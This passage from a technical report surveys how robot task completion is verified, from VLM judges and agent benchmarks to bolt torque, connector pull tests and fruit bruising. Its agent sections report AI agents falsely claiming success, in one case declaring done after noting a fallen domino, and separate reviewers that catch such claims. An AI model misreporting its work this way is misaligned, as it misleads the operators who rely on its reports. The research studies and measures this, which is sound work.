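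The newer models were better at ranking finished attempts than at following what happened during them. The attempt GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score was the most complete one for that task at least three times out of four. But when it compared pairs of images, it detected only 36% of the moments when the robot lost progress, and about two thirds of the losses it reported were false. When it received the whole sequence, about a quarter of the losses it reported were false, but it detected only 24% of the real ones.

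These models detected dropped objects more easily than misplaced ones, because a correct grasp and release looks like progress unless the judge compares the destination with the instruction. Some judges did better when a finished goal came undone, as when a connector springs back, and two specialised models detected more than half of those cases.

A judge's verdict can also depend on text supplied with the pictures. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) reports that a log that recorded success made Qwen models accept most near misses, but barely affected the GPT and Claude models tested.

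### Using a judge while the robot works

A judge can also decide whether the robot should try again. Pacaud and colleagues connected Guardian to a robot system that divides a task into steps. Guardian checked the plan and then compared images from before and after each step. If it detected a failure, the system made a new plan or repeated the step, with up to three retries.

On ten simulated tasks, average success rose from 0.45 without a judge to 0.54 with Guardian. With the original model, not trained on robot failures, as the judge, it was 0.49. Some of the improvement may come from extra attempts, since even a mediocre judge lets the robot try again after some of its failures.

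The researchers also ran three tasks on a physical arm. In half the runs, a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one while the robot was working. These are the combined totals for the three tasks.

| Judge | Successes in 60 normal runs | Successes in 60 disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| Original model | 28 | 25 |
| Trained on failures, verdict only | 41 | 33 |
| Guardian, with written reasoning | 44 | 38 |

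The original model helped in disturbed runs but appeared to do harm in normal ones, though the drop from 34 to 28 is small enough to be chance. Harm could occur if the model rejected steps that had gone well and made the robot repeat them. This is less of a risk when people disturb the task, because more of the steps the model checks have actually failed. The false rejection rate matters more when a verdict triggers an action than when it only adds a label.

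Guardian's balanced accuracy on FailBench was only 0.63 across many sources, so its success here does not mean that it would help every robot. Pacaud and colleagues tested it with one control system and a type of arm on which it had already performed well. The success rates also don't reflect the drawbacks of retrying. If a judge wrongly rejects a seated connector, the robot may pull it out and push it in again, which wears the contacts and could bend a pin.

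### Comparing the scene with an expected image

A robot system can work out what success should look like and compare that picture with the camera image, instead of asking a model whether an attempt looks successful. Mania, Neumann and colleagues (2025, *Towards Autonomous Verification*) developed this method at the University of Bremen for a robot that handles sterility-testing kits, which contain transparent canisters and small coloured caps.

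The method uses a detailed simulation of the laboratory, in which a simulated arm copies the physical arm's movements. Suppose the robot has to put a red cap on a canister but fails to pick the cap up, and the touch sensors are too noisy to reveal the mistake. The simulated grasp still succeeds, so the simulated canister ends up with a cap. The program then renders the simulated scene from the physical camera's position and compares the two canisters. The missing cap on the real canister shows that the action failed.

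The simulated copy depends on the robot's joint readings, so it can share errors with the completion signal, but the camera adds evidence that was not used to produce that signal. The method also relies on the simulation showing correctly what success looks like. If a designer modelled the connector without its latch, the expected image would match an unlatched connector.

Mania and colleagues tested the comparison on 1,713 images of caps that were in place or missing. Comparing whole objects worked less well than comparing only the part where the cap should be, because a small cap changes few pixels and transparent plastic is hard to render accurately. The best method compared descriptions of that part, such as its colour, instead of its pixels. The experiments covered two kinds of cap to attach and one to remove, and they do not show how well the method would detect a loose cap.

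A program that looks only at the part expected to change, such as the cap, misses damage elsewhere. Comparing the whole scene with its expected image could, in principle, reveal a spill or a fallen bottle that nobody had thought to ask about. The cropped pictures in FailBench have the same limitation. A system could use the crop to judge the goal and search the full picture separately for unexpected changes, although neither study tested this.

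### Grading the quality of a success

A few projects grade how well the robot did the task. In *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had ten experts score more than 6,000 attempts by physical robots on a scale from 1 to 10. The experts considered whether the robot completed the task, how smoothly it moved, whether it had visible collisions or dropped anything, and how long it took.

Each expert's ranking largely agreed with that of the others, averaging 0.91 on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The plain success label agreed with the experts' scores at only 0.53. A formula that combined measured smoothness, time, collisions and completion reached 0.78 with weights chosen by hand and 0.90 with weights fitted to expert rankings.

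The researchers then trained a VLM to predict the scores from video and a summary of joint motion. Its predictions agreed with the experts at 0.81, and it identified successes with 90.6% accuracy. On 50 attempts with unfamiliar tasks and arms, these figures fell to 0.71 and 80%. One general-purpose VLM without this training gave scores almost unrelated to the experts'.

These grades contain more information about harm than a success label does, but a single number mixes harm with speed and smoothness. A slow, gentle insertion could receive the same score as a fast one that knocked the housing. The experts also could not mark down damage that was not visible in the video, such as a bent pin inside the connector. Liu and colleagues say that their collision criterion is not a complete safety certification. A factory that wants to use such a grade to assess damage should record the collision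 part separately.

*BOT-Scale* (2026) deducts points for flaws, even in successful runs. The policy SimVLA succeeded in 94.3% of 1,000 runs but lost 4.33 points out of 100 for flaws in its successes, while another policy, StarVLA-OFT, lost 2.87. The total scores had margins of error between 0.9 and 1.5 points, so some of the smaller differences that *BOT-Scale* highlights, such as a 0.57-point gap between two policies with almost equal success rates, could be due to chance.

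A simpler approach is to add one label between success and failure. In *ArmnetBench*, people watched seven policies attempt 12 tasks and labelled each attempt as successful, suboptimal or failed. "Suboptimal" meant the robot achieved the goal with a poor finish. They gave this label to 89 of the 2,518 attempts (3.5%), and Selvaraj and colleagues say the label was used conservatively.

The label looks more informative when failed attempts are excluded. The robots reached the goal in 779 attempts, and 11% of these had a poor finish. The share was 8% (14 of 185) for π0.5, the most successful policy, and 22% (15 of 69) for SmolVLA, the least successful. These shares are rough because there were so few cases, but a plain success rate would not show the difference at all.

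Tests of judges often leave out borderline attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues excluded the suboptimal attempts from one source because they were ambiguous, and near-completions and partial successes from two others. This makes the right answer clearer, but the test then provides little evidence of how a judge handles a task that the robot finished badly.

Even a label for poor finishes would not capture gradual damage. During the *ArmnetBench* tests, a carton of eye drops and the Velcro used in the cable tasks wore down, which Selvaraj and colleagues mention because it may have changed how difficult the tasks were. None of the 2,518 labels records which attempts caused the wear, and a judge that reviews one recording at a time would probably not detect it either.

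## Experiments on AI agents that decide for themselves when a task is done

A general-purpose AI model can also control the robot, choosing each movement from camera images and deciding when to stop. Its final statement is then the completion signal. Two studies from 2026 measure how often that statement is wrong. In both, the agent has to declare the task complete, and reaching the goal does not end the attempt. A scoring program hidden from the agent then judges the physical result from the simulator's record.

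Many robot tests cannot measure how well an agent judges when a task is done. In *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026), six models controlled a simulated arm, and a goal test ended each attempt as soon as the task was complete. The models could therefore call "done" only while the task was unfinished, so all 287 "done" calls were wrong. These calls ended about a fifth of the 1,400 failed attempts, but the test could not show whether a model would have recognised a success.

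### Reaching the goal and reporting it

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, built VIGIL, a set of 1,000 short tasks, or episodes, in simulated houses. At each step, the agent receives one first-person colour image and can move, look up or down, act on an object or submit its final report. It isn't told whether an action worked. The report contains a status, such as "success" or "fail", or, when the task is to find out an object's state, "open" or "closed". A task to turn on a lamp has four possible outcomes.

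| Outcome | Lamp at the end | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Missed execution | Off | "Fail", or no report |
| Post-attainment drift | On | None, because the agent keeps acting until its steps run out |
| Unsupported commitment | Off | "Success" |
| Verified success | On | "Success" |

VIGIL measures the share of episodes in which a model has met the goal at the end, and the share in which it has also ended with a correct report. Among the 20 models tested, some with similar scores on the first measure differed by up to 19.7 percentage points on the second. The largest difference was between Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, shown here with two other models.

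| Model, 1,000 episodes each | Goal reached | Reached and correctly reported | Reached but never reported | False reports of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 4 | 225 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 17 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 201 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 15 | 650 |

InternVL reached the goal almost as often as Doubao, but in half of those episodes it never reported anything and mostly kept moving around the house. Chen and colleagues calculated that InternVL's second score would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1% if every episode had ended with a report of "success". But reporting success every time would catch no failures.

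Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, falsely reported success in 650 of its 748 failed episodes, a miss rate of 87%, even though its two scores were only 4 points apart. The scores were close because it seldom reached the goal and nearly always submitted a report. InternVL's miss rate was only 8%, but it submitted a report in just 28% of all episodes. Neither the gap between the scores nor the miss rate is enough to judge an agent's reports.

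In the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, between 65% and 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress towards the goal. The experiment cannot show whether the models misjudged the scene or used "success" as a default way to end the episode.

The second score also depends on whether a model follows the reporting instructions. RoboBrain2.5-4B scored 0% on the tasks about an object's state because it never used the required words, such as "open" and "closed". The wording of the prompt mattered less. When Chen and colleagues removed two warnings against claiming success too early and retested 20 model configurations, the second score changed by at most 4.8 points.

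### False claims by newer agents

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 30 simulated tasks, including solving the Tower of Hanoi, finding a fake coin with a balance, and inserting a graphics card. The two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, could use tools and write programs. They received colour and depth images and the robot's joint and gripper readings, and they could ask for another look at any time.

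The hidden scorer used the recorded positions of the objects. It counted an episode as successful only if the agent had reached the goal without breaking the task's rules, such as the ban on illegal moves in the Tower of Hanoi. It also rejected episodes in which the simulated physics had gone wrong, for example if an object jumped without being touched.

The study's main purpose was to compare 13 interfaces, or ways for an agent to command the robot, from setting joint angles to calling ready-made skills such as "pick" and "place". For the analysis of completion claims, each agent attempted every task once with each interface, giving 390 episodes in total. The published percentages match these counts.

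| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes, all claimed as complete | 273 | 280 |
| Failed episodes claimed as complete | 96 | 78 |
| Failed episodes not claimed as complete | 21 | 32 |
| Miss rate of the claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| Share of completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the claim | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The agents claimed success every time they succeeded, so a missing claim reliably indicated a failure. But they also claimed success in most of the episodes they failed, so the balanced accuracy of their claims was not far above guessing. The share of claims that were false was much lower than the miss rate (the share of failures claimed as successes) because the agents succeeded in about 70% of episodes.

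That share would rise if the same agents did harder work. Bai and colleagues also ran 650 episodes on a physical arm, using versions of five of the tasks. Claude Code's success rate fell from 80% in simulation to 39% on the arm, and Codex's fell from 75% to 57%. The published claim rates cover only simulation, but if the miss rates stayed the same and the agents still claimed every success, about 56% of Claude Code's claims on the arm would be false, and about 35% of Codex's.

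The miss rate may depend on how the agent has to report. In *RUIBench*, an agent could declare the task done, give up, or continue until it ran out of turns or time. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead told agents to call "done" either when the task was complete or when they could not proceed, and to state separately whether they had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra, again running in Codex, wrongly claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts, compared with 78 of 110 in *RUIBench*. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 failures with one control program and 11 of 41 with another.

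Some of those failures ended at a time or tool limit before the agent could make any claim. Excluding them raises the rate to 3 of 17 for Astra and to 48% for both versions of Opus. The comparison shows that a miss rate measured with one set of tasks and reporting rules may not apply to another. It does not prove that a separate yes-or-no question makes reports more honest, because the tasks also differed between the studies.

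### A fresh judge with the same images

An agent might wrongly claim success because its cameras did not show the failure. To test this, Bai and colleagues had a new copy of GPT-6 Astra judge the outcome from the task instruction, any hint, and the last images the agent received before it declared completion. The judge did not receive the agent's earlier reasoning or its account of what it had done.

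In one episode, Codex had to stand dominoes in a line so that they would topple onto a bell. Codex mentioned in its closing statement that a blue domino had fallen, but still declared the task done. The fresh judge saw the fallen domino in the last image and concluded that the chain was broken.

The analysis covered 23 of the 30 tasks. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and accepted 95.4% and 98.7% of their true ones. These percentages are consistent with 47 false claims by each agent, of which the judge recognised 33 for Claude Code and 38 for Codex. Claude Code had made 23 of its 33 recognised false claims (69.7%) without asking for another look, and Codex had made 35 of its 38 (92.1%) that way.

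Agents therefore often had evidence of failure but did not use it. The system sent new images after every reply that moved the arm, so even an agent that did not look again usually had a recent picture. Bai and colleagues do not give the corresponding figures for true claims, so it is unclear whether agents that looked again made better judgments.

A separate reviewer could use this evidence without a new sensor. Suppose each agent also made about 240 true claims in the 23 tasks, which is close to what the published rates allow. Without a reviewer, about 16% of accepted claims would be false. A reviewer would reduce this to about 6% for Claude Code and 4% for Codex, but would also reject about 11 true claims from Claude Code and 3 from Codex.

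When the agent was Codex, the reviewer was the same model and used the same cameras, so the two were not very independent by the measures described earlier. The reviewer differed mainly in what it had been told and asked. Its better judgment could have come from not having the agent's history, from seeing only the last images, or from having only to judge the result. Bai and colleagues did not ask the agents to judge those images again with their history intact, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

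The judge cannot assess an outcome it cannot see, so Bai and colleagues left out six tasks whose final images did not show the outcome clearly enough. One required the robot to play a tune, and another required it to identify which of three beakers held acid. They also left out folding a T-shirt because neither agent succeeded at it. Going by the totals, these seven tasks accounted for 49 of Claude Code's 96 false claims and 31 of Codex's 78. The judge is therefore known to have recognised only 34% of Claude Code's false claims and 49% of Codex's.

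The claim figures and the judge's results also come from a single starting layout, or test seed, for each task. The 390 episodes per agent repeat 30 scenes with different interfaces, so a scene where failure happens to be easy to see can affect the results up to 13 times.

The hidden scorer could also be wrong, as the audit by Song and colleagues showed for scorers in other simulated tasks. When the scorer and the fresh judge both reject an episode, a scorer error is less likely, because the judge used images instead of recorded positions. When the judge accepts a result that the scorer rejected, either could be wrong.

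Bai and colleagues applied the judge only after the episodes ended. *Gamma* (2026) describes a robot system that checks claims step by step during the task. If the agent claims to have pressed a button that should disappear when pressed, but the button is still visible, the system withholds the claim and the robot tries again.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested a final reviewer on software agents that handled retail customer service. The reviewer rejected 83 of 137 incorrect results (61%), but also 16 of 92 correct ones (17%), a much higher false rejection rate than the fresh judge had in *RUIBench*. As with Guardian, wrongly rejecting good work would cause needless retries.

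### Why checking each action was not enough

Another way to catch failures is to check each action during the task. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that runs an evaluator after every manipulation, whether or not the controlling model calls it. The model has no access to the condition that the evaluator tests. If an action fails, the robot can try again.

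Wang and colleagues calculate how much this could help. If one attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and the evaluator is right with probability α, the chance that the step truly succeeds within k attempts is

p α (1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r), with r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

where r is the chance that the evaluator calls for a retry. With p at 0.85, α at 0.9 and up to five attempts, the chance of completing a step rises to 0.98. A task with ten such steps would then succeed 82% of the time, compared with 20% without checks.

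The formula assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, and that a task is complete once every step is. Wang and colleagues argue that a good system can make retries more likely to succeed by diagnosing the failure and changing its approach. Neither assumption holds in the *RUIBench* results.

Bai and colleagues added automatic checks on grasping and placing to two of the interfaces. The checks agreed with people on 88.6% of 149 actions (97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements) and with the simulator's record on 94.5% of 524 actions. One version only reported failed actions to the agent, while another also tried to correct them automatically. Each version ran for 60 episodes.

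| Check on individual actions | Successful episodes | Failed episodes | Failed episodes claimed as complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| Failed actions reported | 44 | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Failed actions reported and retried | 40 | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

Reporting failed actions prevented at most one false claim. With retries, the share of failures claimed as complete fell to 75.0%, but only because there were more failures. There were 15 false claims, one more than without any check. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the checks helped or harmed. The retries clearly worked badly, since only 2 of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp.

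Better retries would not remove the second assumption. On the physical arm, a program written by Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the distance between them, then wrongly reported the task complete. A check on each placement could pass if it tested only whether the domino was standing where the program had put it, but whether the chain will topple depends on how the dominoes stand relative to one another.

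Feedback on actions gave mixed results in VIGIL as well. Chen and colleagues told the agents when an object was too far away to use or when something blocked their path, but not whether the task was finished. With this feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of reaching the goal rose by 13.9 percentage points, and its score for goals both reached and correctly reported rose by 13.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports in fewer episodes, a drop of 23 points, but it more often ran out of steps without reporting, and its score on the same measure rose by only 0.9 points.

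In the connector task, the arm could pass separate checks on its grip, its alignment and the 8 mm push while the latch stayed open. A check of the whole task would have to examine the latch after the arm lets go.

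## Physical inspection of finished work: fasteners, connectors and picked fruit

A closed latch and an open one can look almost the same on camera, but only the closed one holds when someone pulls on the connector. Physical tests like this can measure the property that matters, or something close to it, while the completion signal often measures something else. A robotic screwdriver stops at a set torque, although the bolt is there to press parts together. An arm that inserts connectors stops at a set depth or force, and a fruit-picking robot counts a success when the fruit reaches the bin.

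### Why the right torque can give the wrong clamp load

Tightening a bolt stretches it slightly, and the stretched bolt pulls back like a stiff spring, pressing the parts together. This clamp load keeps the joint closed. Chambers (1995), in *Preloaded Joint Analysis Methodology for Space Flight Systems*, explains that in a well-designed joint, the bolt usually carries less than 20% of any outside load, because most of the load only relieves the pressure between the parts. If the clamp load is too low, the parts can separate, and the bolt then carries the whole outside load.

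The usual formula for the torque is

T = K · D · F

where T is the torque, D is the bolt's diameter, F is the clamp load, and K is a unitless number that depends mainly on friction. Barrett (1990), in *Fastener Torque*, gives values of K for several friction coefficients, assuming the same friction in the threads and under the bolt's head. For an 8 mm bolt tightened to 20 N·m, these values give the following clamp loads. They are approximate, because K also depends slightly on the shape of the thread.

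| Friction coefficient | K | Clamp load at 20 N·m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.074 | 33.8 kN |
| 0.10 | 0.133 | 18.8 kN |
| 0.15 | 0.189 | 13.2 kN |
| 0.20 | 0.250 | 10.0 kN |

The screwdriver would report the same success in every row. If the joint needs 13 kN, the bolt in the last row falls short despite that report. The bolt in the top row could be damaged, because a common grade of steel bolt would stretch permanently before it reached 33.8 kN.

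Friction matters so much because it absorbs most of the torque. Without friction, Barrett's formula gives a K of only about 0.025 for an 8 mm bolt with a standard thread, so at a friction coefficient of 0.15, only about an eighth of the torque stretches the bolt. Friction under the head absorbs about half, and friction in the threads absorbs the rest.

A more accurate tool doesn't solve this problem. Barrett lists digital torque wrenches as accurate to within 1% of full scale, but gives errors of 15 to 30% in the clamp load when the operator controls only torque. Testing the finished bolt with a second torque wrench would be a weak check, because the same friction affects both readings.

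### How much the clamp load varies in practice

In its standard for threaded fasteners on space hardware, NASA (2021) publishes results from ten sets of fasteners, each tightened three times to about 51 N·m. The clamp loads ranged from 13.6 to 34.5 kN and averaged 21.0 kN. NASA calls this variation unusually high and advises engineers who see such results to look for the cause.

The individual results suggest that much of the variation came from the fasteners. The same two sets gave the highest clamp loads in all three rounds, so loosening the bolts and retightening them to the same torque would not have evened out the loads.

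NASA also gives default error values for engineers to assume when they have no better data and the joint can still do its job if its parts separate. If their own tests show more variation, they have to use the larger figure or reduce the variation. The table compares these defaults with Barrett's figures. A relative cost of 1 is the cost of tightening by feel.

| What the operator controls | NASA's default error in clamp load | Barrett's range | Barrett's relative cost |
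|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | ±25% lubricated, ±35% dry | ±15 to 30% | 1.5 |
| Angle of turn | ±25% | ±15 to 30% | 3 |
| Torque and angle together | None given | ±10 to 25% | None given |
| Stretch of the bolt | ±10% | ±1 to 8% | 15 |

Even a correct clamp load can fall after the robot has reported success. The high points on the surfaces flatten under pressure, which lets the bolt shorten slightly. Chambers puts the loss at 2 to 10% for typical metal joints. For a lubricated bolt tightened with a hand torque wrench, Chambers combines a 5% loss with the tightening error and gets a final load of 71% to 125% of the intended load. *PMUT-Based System for Continuous Monitoring of Bolted Joints Preload* notes that torque control cannot monitor the load after tightening, so finding this loss requires another kind of measurement.

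### Torque-angle curves

Many electric screwdrivers can record the angle of turn as well as the torque. At first the bolt turns freely and the torque stays low. Once the head touches the part, each further degree stretches the bolt and squeezes the parts together, so the torque rises at a roughly constant rate. If the bolt begins to stretch permanently, the torque rises more slowly.

The shape of this curve can reveal faults that the final torque does not. A bolt that enters its hole crookedly may reach the target torque after too few turns, before its head has touched anything. If the threads are stripping, the torque levels off or falls. A missing washer changes the number of turns before the torque starts to climb.

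The curve can also reveal unusual friction. The clamp load depends on how far the bolt has turned since its head made contact, so a bolt that reaches the target torque after less turning probably has a lower clamp load. In the 8 mm example, a bolt with a friction coefficient of 0.20 would turn about half as far after contact as one with a coefficient of 0.10. Barrett recommends comparing each curve with a set recorded earlier on the same kind of joint.

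This check takes little extra work if the screwdriver already records torque and angle, but it is only partly independent of the completion signal. Both come from the same tool, and the software uses torque to detect when the head makes contact, which is where it starts measuring the angle. The angle needed for a given load also depends on the stiffness of the parts, so a soft gasket or a burr under the head can make the result wrong.

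### Measuring the stretch with ultrasound

An ultrasonic instrument measures the bolt itself, so friction doesn't affect the reading. It sends a pulse of sound into one end and times the echo from the other. Tension delays the echo because it stretches the bolt and changes the speed of sound in the metal. *Research on the Measurement Technology for Pretension Stress on Small-Sized Bolts* describes this change in speed as the acoustoelastic effect. The instrument converts the delay into a force.

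A 40 mm length of the 8 mm bolt stretches by less than 0.1 mm when carrying 13.2 kN. Two bolts of the same type can differ in length by more than that, so the operator normally needs a reading from the same bolt before it was tightened.

The conversion also has to fit the type of bolt. *Inspection of wind turbine bolted connections using the ultrasonic phased array system* first compared the ultrasonic readings with those of a strain gauge, a sensor that measures how much metal deforms. Interpreting the later scans, which included a 36 mm bolt tightened to 300 kN, required the result of this comparison.

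For the best accuracy, Barrett advises using bolts with flat, parallel ends, placing the sensor on the bolt's centreline and leaving it there during tightening. A robot cell could meet these conditions for a few critical bolts, but doing so for every screw in a cheap product would be hard to justify. The method's main advantage as an independent check is that its errors come from temperature, calibration and sensor contact, while the torque signal's largest error comes from friction.

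### What force and touch reveal about a connector

The resistance to inserting a connector also forms a curve. *REASSEMBLE* (Sliwowski, Jadav and colleagues, 2025) averaged the force readings from many insertions of a waterproof connector. The force stayed low for the first fifth of the motion, then rose as the plug touched the socket and the operator searched for the right alignment. About three quarters of the way through, it dropped briefly as the plug lined up, then rose again until the connector snapped into place.

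As with the Ethernet plugs described earlier, a rise in force can mean either progress or a jam, so a single peak would not have been enough to identify this sequence. The robot in *CoTacWAM* (2026) therefore uses a small neural network to track the forces at both gripper fingers and the motion of the arm and gripper over time. Steady movement followed by a snap suggests progress, while rising force with no movement suggests a jam.

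The absence of force is ambiguous as well. In *AI-based Framework for Robust Model-Based Connector Mating in Robotic Wire Harness Installation (2025)*, a robot looks for the socket by pressing the connector down at a series of points. If a downward movement ends without reaching the set contact force, the search returns success, since the connector has presumably entered the opening. The robot would also meet no resistance if it had dropped the connector, so the program needs another test to rule that out.

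Touch sensors in the gripper can show which way a part is misaligned. *Memory-updated-based Framework for 100% Reliable Flexible Flat Cables Insertion (2025)* recorded 385 insertions of a thin, flat cable, with the starting position shifted sideways in steps of 0.05 mm. The sideways force at the fingers fell when the cable was too far to the right and rose when it was too far to the left. A camera above the work would have to detect a shift of a few hundredths of a millimetre to give the same information.

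Robots also insert connectors more successfully when they can use force and touch. *ContactDP (2026)* reports success rates across three connector sizes of 40.0 to 70.4% with vision alone, 87.4 to 93.2% with force added, and 95.8 to 100% with touch as well. These rates show that the extra sensors provide information the images lacked, but they don't measure how well the robot could judge a finished insertion.

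The completion rule can require several of these signals to agree. In the connector experiments with GPT-6 Astra, Shan and colleagues told the model to let go only when several camera views showed the connector engaged and the forces had fallen almost to their starting level. The force condition helps because a connector still wedged against the socket usually keeps pushing back.

### What REASSEMBLE records beyond video

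Developing checks that use force and sound requires recordings that include those signals as well as video. Sliwowski and colleagues recorded 4,551 actions, 4,035 of them successful, as people steered a robot arm to assemble and disassemble a standard test board. The actions were picking, inserting, removing and placing 17 objects, including pegs, gears and electrical connectors. The operators used a hand controller that pushed back with a scaled-down version of the force on the robot, so they could feel when a part caught or slipped into place.

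Besides three ordinary cameras, the equipment recorded

- forces and torques in all directions at the robot's wrist
- sound from one microphone on the gripper and two on the external cameras
- the positions, velocities and efforts of the joints, and the width of the gripper's opening
- changes in brightness at each pixel, from an event camera, which responds to movement much faster than ordinary video

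The recordings keep their original timing, so a researcher can match a click to the force and movement at the same moment. Each action is also labeled as a success or failure.

A gentle nudge can distinguish a seated part from a stuck one, even if they look alike beforehand. In one recording, a peg had stuck after insertion, and the operator nudged it with the robot. The event camera clearly captured the peg moving once it came free, whereas a seated peg would have stayed where it was.

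Sliwowski and colleagues also had the robot try to insert a large gear autonomously ten times, and it succeeded seven times. The main cause of failure was that the robot finished its search movement without getting the gear into place, so a completion signal based on the end of the movement would have wrongly indicated success.

They trained one program to monitor the work using only the wrist camera, and it was 96% accurate. The researchers had labelled images near the start of each recording as before the action and those at the end as its result. These are easier to tell apart than a fully seated connector and an almost seated one, where the video judges described earlier did little better than guessing. The force and sound recordings may help with that harder problem, but the success labels do not record whether an insertion bent a pin or scratched a contact.

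### Detecting the snap on two robots

The snap of a latch may be easier to detect than its final position. Kumar and colleagues ran live tests of the joint-velocity network described earlier, using two arms and 15 true snaps for each part. They had trained it only on data from the first arm, and the second had more friction in its joints.

| Part | Snaps detected, first arm | Snaps detected, second arm |
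|---|---|---|
| Marker cap | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Highlighter cap | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| USB-C cable | 13 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Lens in a frame | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Emergency-stop button | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Bottle lid | 15 of 15 | Not tested |

On the five parts that both arms handled, the network detected 96% of the snaps on the first arm and 83% on the second. The USB-C cable, the part most like the connector in this report's example, produced a quick, weak jolt. A factory using the second arm might reject almost half of its good USB-C connections, although 15 trials are too few for a precise rate.

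More importantly, every one of these trials ended with a real snap, so they show how often the network would overlook a good connector, but not its miss rate, which is how often it would report a snap when the latch had stayed open.

Kumar and colleagues did include recordings without snaps in an earlier test, which used half-second pieces of data. The published scores correspond to 10 false alarms in 6,600 pieces, or 0.15%. On the robot, however, the network classifies a new piece 100 times per second. At this error rate, the 300 classifications in a three-second push would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time if their errors were independent. The true figure is probably lower because consecutive pieces overlap, but measuring it would require tests with connectors that failed to latch.

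A microphone on the body of the gripper picked up the snaps weakly or inconsistently, while one placed where the gripper met the parts picked them up much more reliably. A factory would also have to test the microphone with its other machines running, since a click from a nearby station could sound like a latch closing.

A snap detector can prevent damage as well as check for success. When the network detected the lens snapping into its frame, the controller immediately made the arm less stiff. This lowered the average peak force from 22.4 N with fixed stiffness to 16.3 N. All 15 insertions succeeded with the detector, and 11 of 15 without it. A trial counted as a success only if the part was fully seated with no visible damage.

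### Pulling on the finished connector

A pull test shows whether a connector's latch holds, whereas a click shows only that something snapped. The robot grips the connector, pulls backwards with a set force and records how far it moves. A latched connector moves by the small amount of play in the latch and then stops, while an unlatched one keeps moving.

The test pull has to be strong enough to pull out an unlatched connector but too weak to pull out a latched one. Suppose unlatched connectors of one type slide out at up to 10 N, while latched ones hold to at least 60 N. A pull of 25 N would distinguish them, with some room for variation on either side. The factory would have to measure both limits on its own connectors, including some deliberately left unlatched.

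A gripper that slips during insertion can produce a false success on the depth signal. Slipping during the pull test instead lets the arm move back while the connector stays in place, so the test rejects a good connection. Gripper slip is therefore unlikely to make a bad connection pass both checks. A connector that has jammed crookedly is more dangerous, because it may hold at 25 N even though its latch is open.

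The pulling force also needs a limit to protect the parts. Sliwowski and colleagues warn that pulling a plug too hard can move the whole board, and that excessive force during insertion can damage connectors. Pulling on the cable instead of the connector body also tests the joint between the cable and its terminals, which is useful if that joint matters but puts extra load on it.

Neither kind of pull would reliably find a bent pin. Passing a small current through each contact would reveal a pin that had missed its socket, but might not reveal a bent pin that still touched it.

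### Bruises that appear after picking

Damage to picked fruit can become visible hours or weeks after the robot reports success. A gripper that squeezes too hard can break cells under the skin without breaking the skin itself, and the damaged flesh softens or turns brown over time. A judge that reviews only the recording of the pick cannot detect damage that is not yet visible.

*ANGEL* (Patel, Vazquez Pantoja and colleagues, 2025) describes a soft gripper that closes around a fruit like a drawstring bag. In tests, a person held the gripper while its motors closed it automatically, and it picked all 56 tomatoes without visible damage. Five days later, the researchers found bruises on 5 of the tomatoes (8.6% of the 23 medium ones and 9.0% of the 33 small ones). The marks were 2 to 4 mm long and did not lead to mould.

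Patel and colleagues had also tried to find a safe force by pressing 24 other tomatoes until they burst or bruised permanently. The gripper's measured forces stayed well below the average force that caused this damage, but some tomatoes still bruised. One possible reason is that the researchers checked the pressed tomatoes for immediate damage, while a smaller force may cause a bruise that develops later. Another is that they recorded the upward pull on the fruit, which may differ from how hard the gripper squeezed it. Without hand-picked tomatoes for comparison, they also couldn't rule out that handling after the harvest caused some of the bruises.

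A larger trial with apples did include hand-picked fruit. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-armed robot that holds apples by suction and twists them off the tree. The robot succeeded in 80.0% of 1,738 attempts in two commercial orchards. It uses pressure sensors to detect whether it has attached an apple and whether it still holds it, but air pressure gives little information about the flesh under the skin.

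The researchers stored apples from one day's harvest in the cold for a month and then inspected them.

| How the apples were picked | Apples inspected | Bruised | Punctured |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 173 | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| By hand, then moved through the robot's conveyors | 188 | 1.1% | 10.4% |
| By the robot at 60% of its maximum speed setting | 188 | 4.9% | 19.1% |
| By the robot at 95% of its maximum speed setting | 198 | 2.4% | 11.8% |

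The apples in the second row went through the conveyors but not the arms, and they had no more bruises than the apples that were only hand-picked, so the extra bruises probably came from picking by the arms. Punctures were more common than bruises in every group, and the conveyors may have added some of them. The slower robot did more damage than the faster one, but only about 9 of its apples had bruises, compared with about 5 for the faster robot, so the difference in bruising could be due to chance.

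About 34% of the robot-picked apples had also lost their stems. A camera could have detected this immediately, but the robot's success rate did not account for missing stems. At the 95% speed setting, 100 attempts would produce about 80 picked apples on average, of which 2 would later show bruises, 9 would have punctures and 27 would have no stem. Some apples could have more than one fault.

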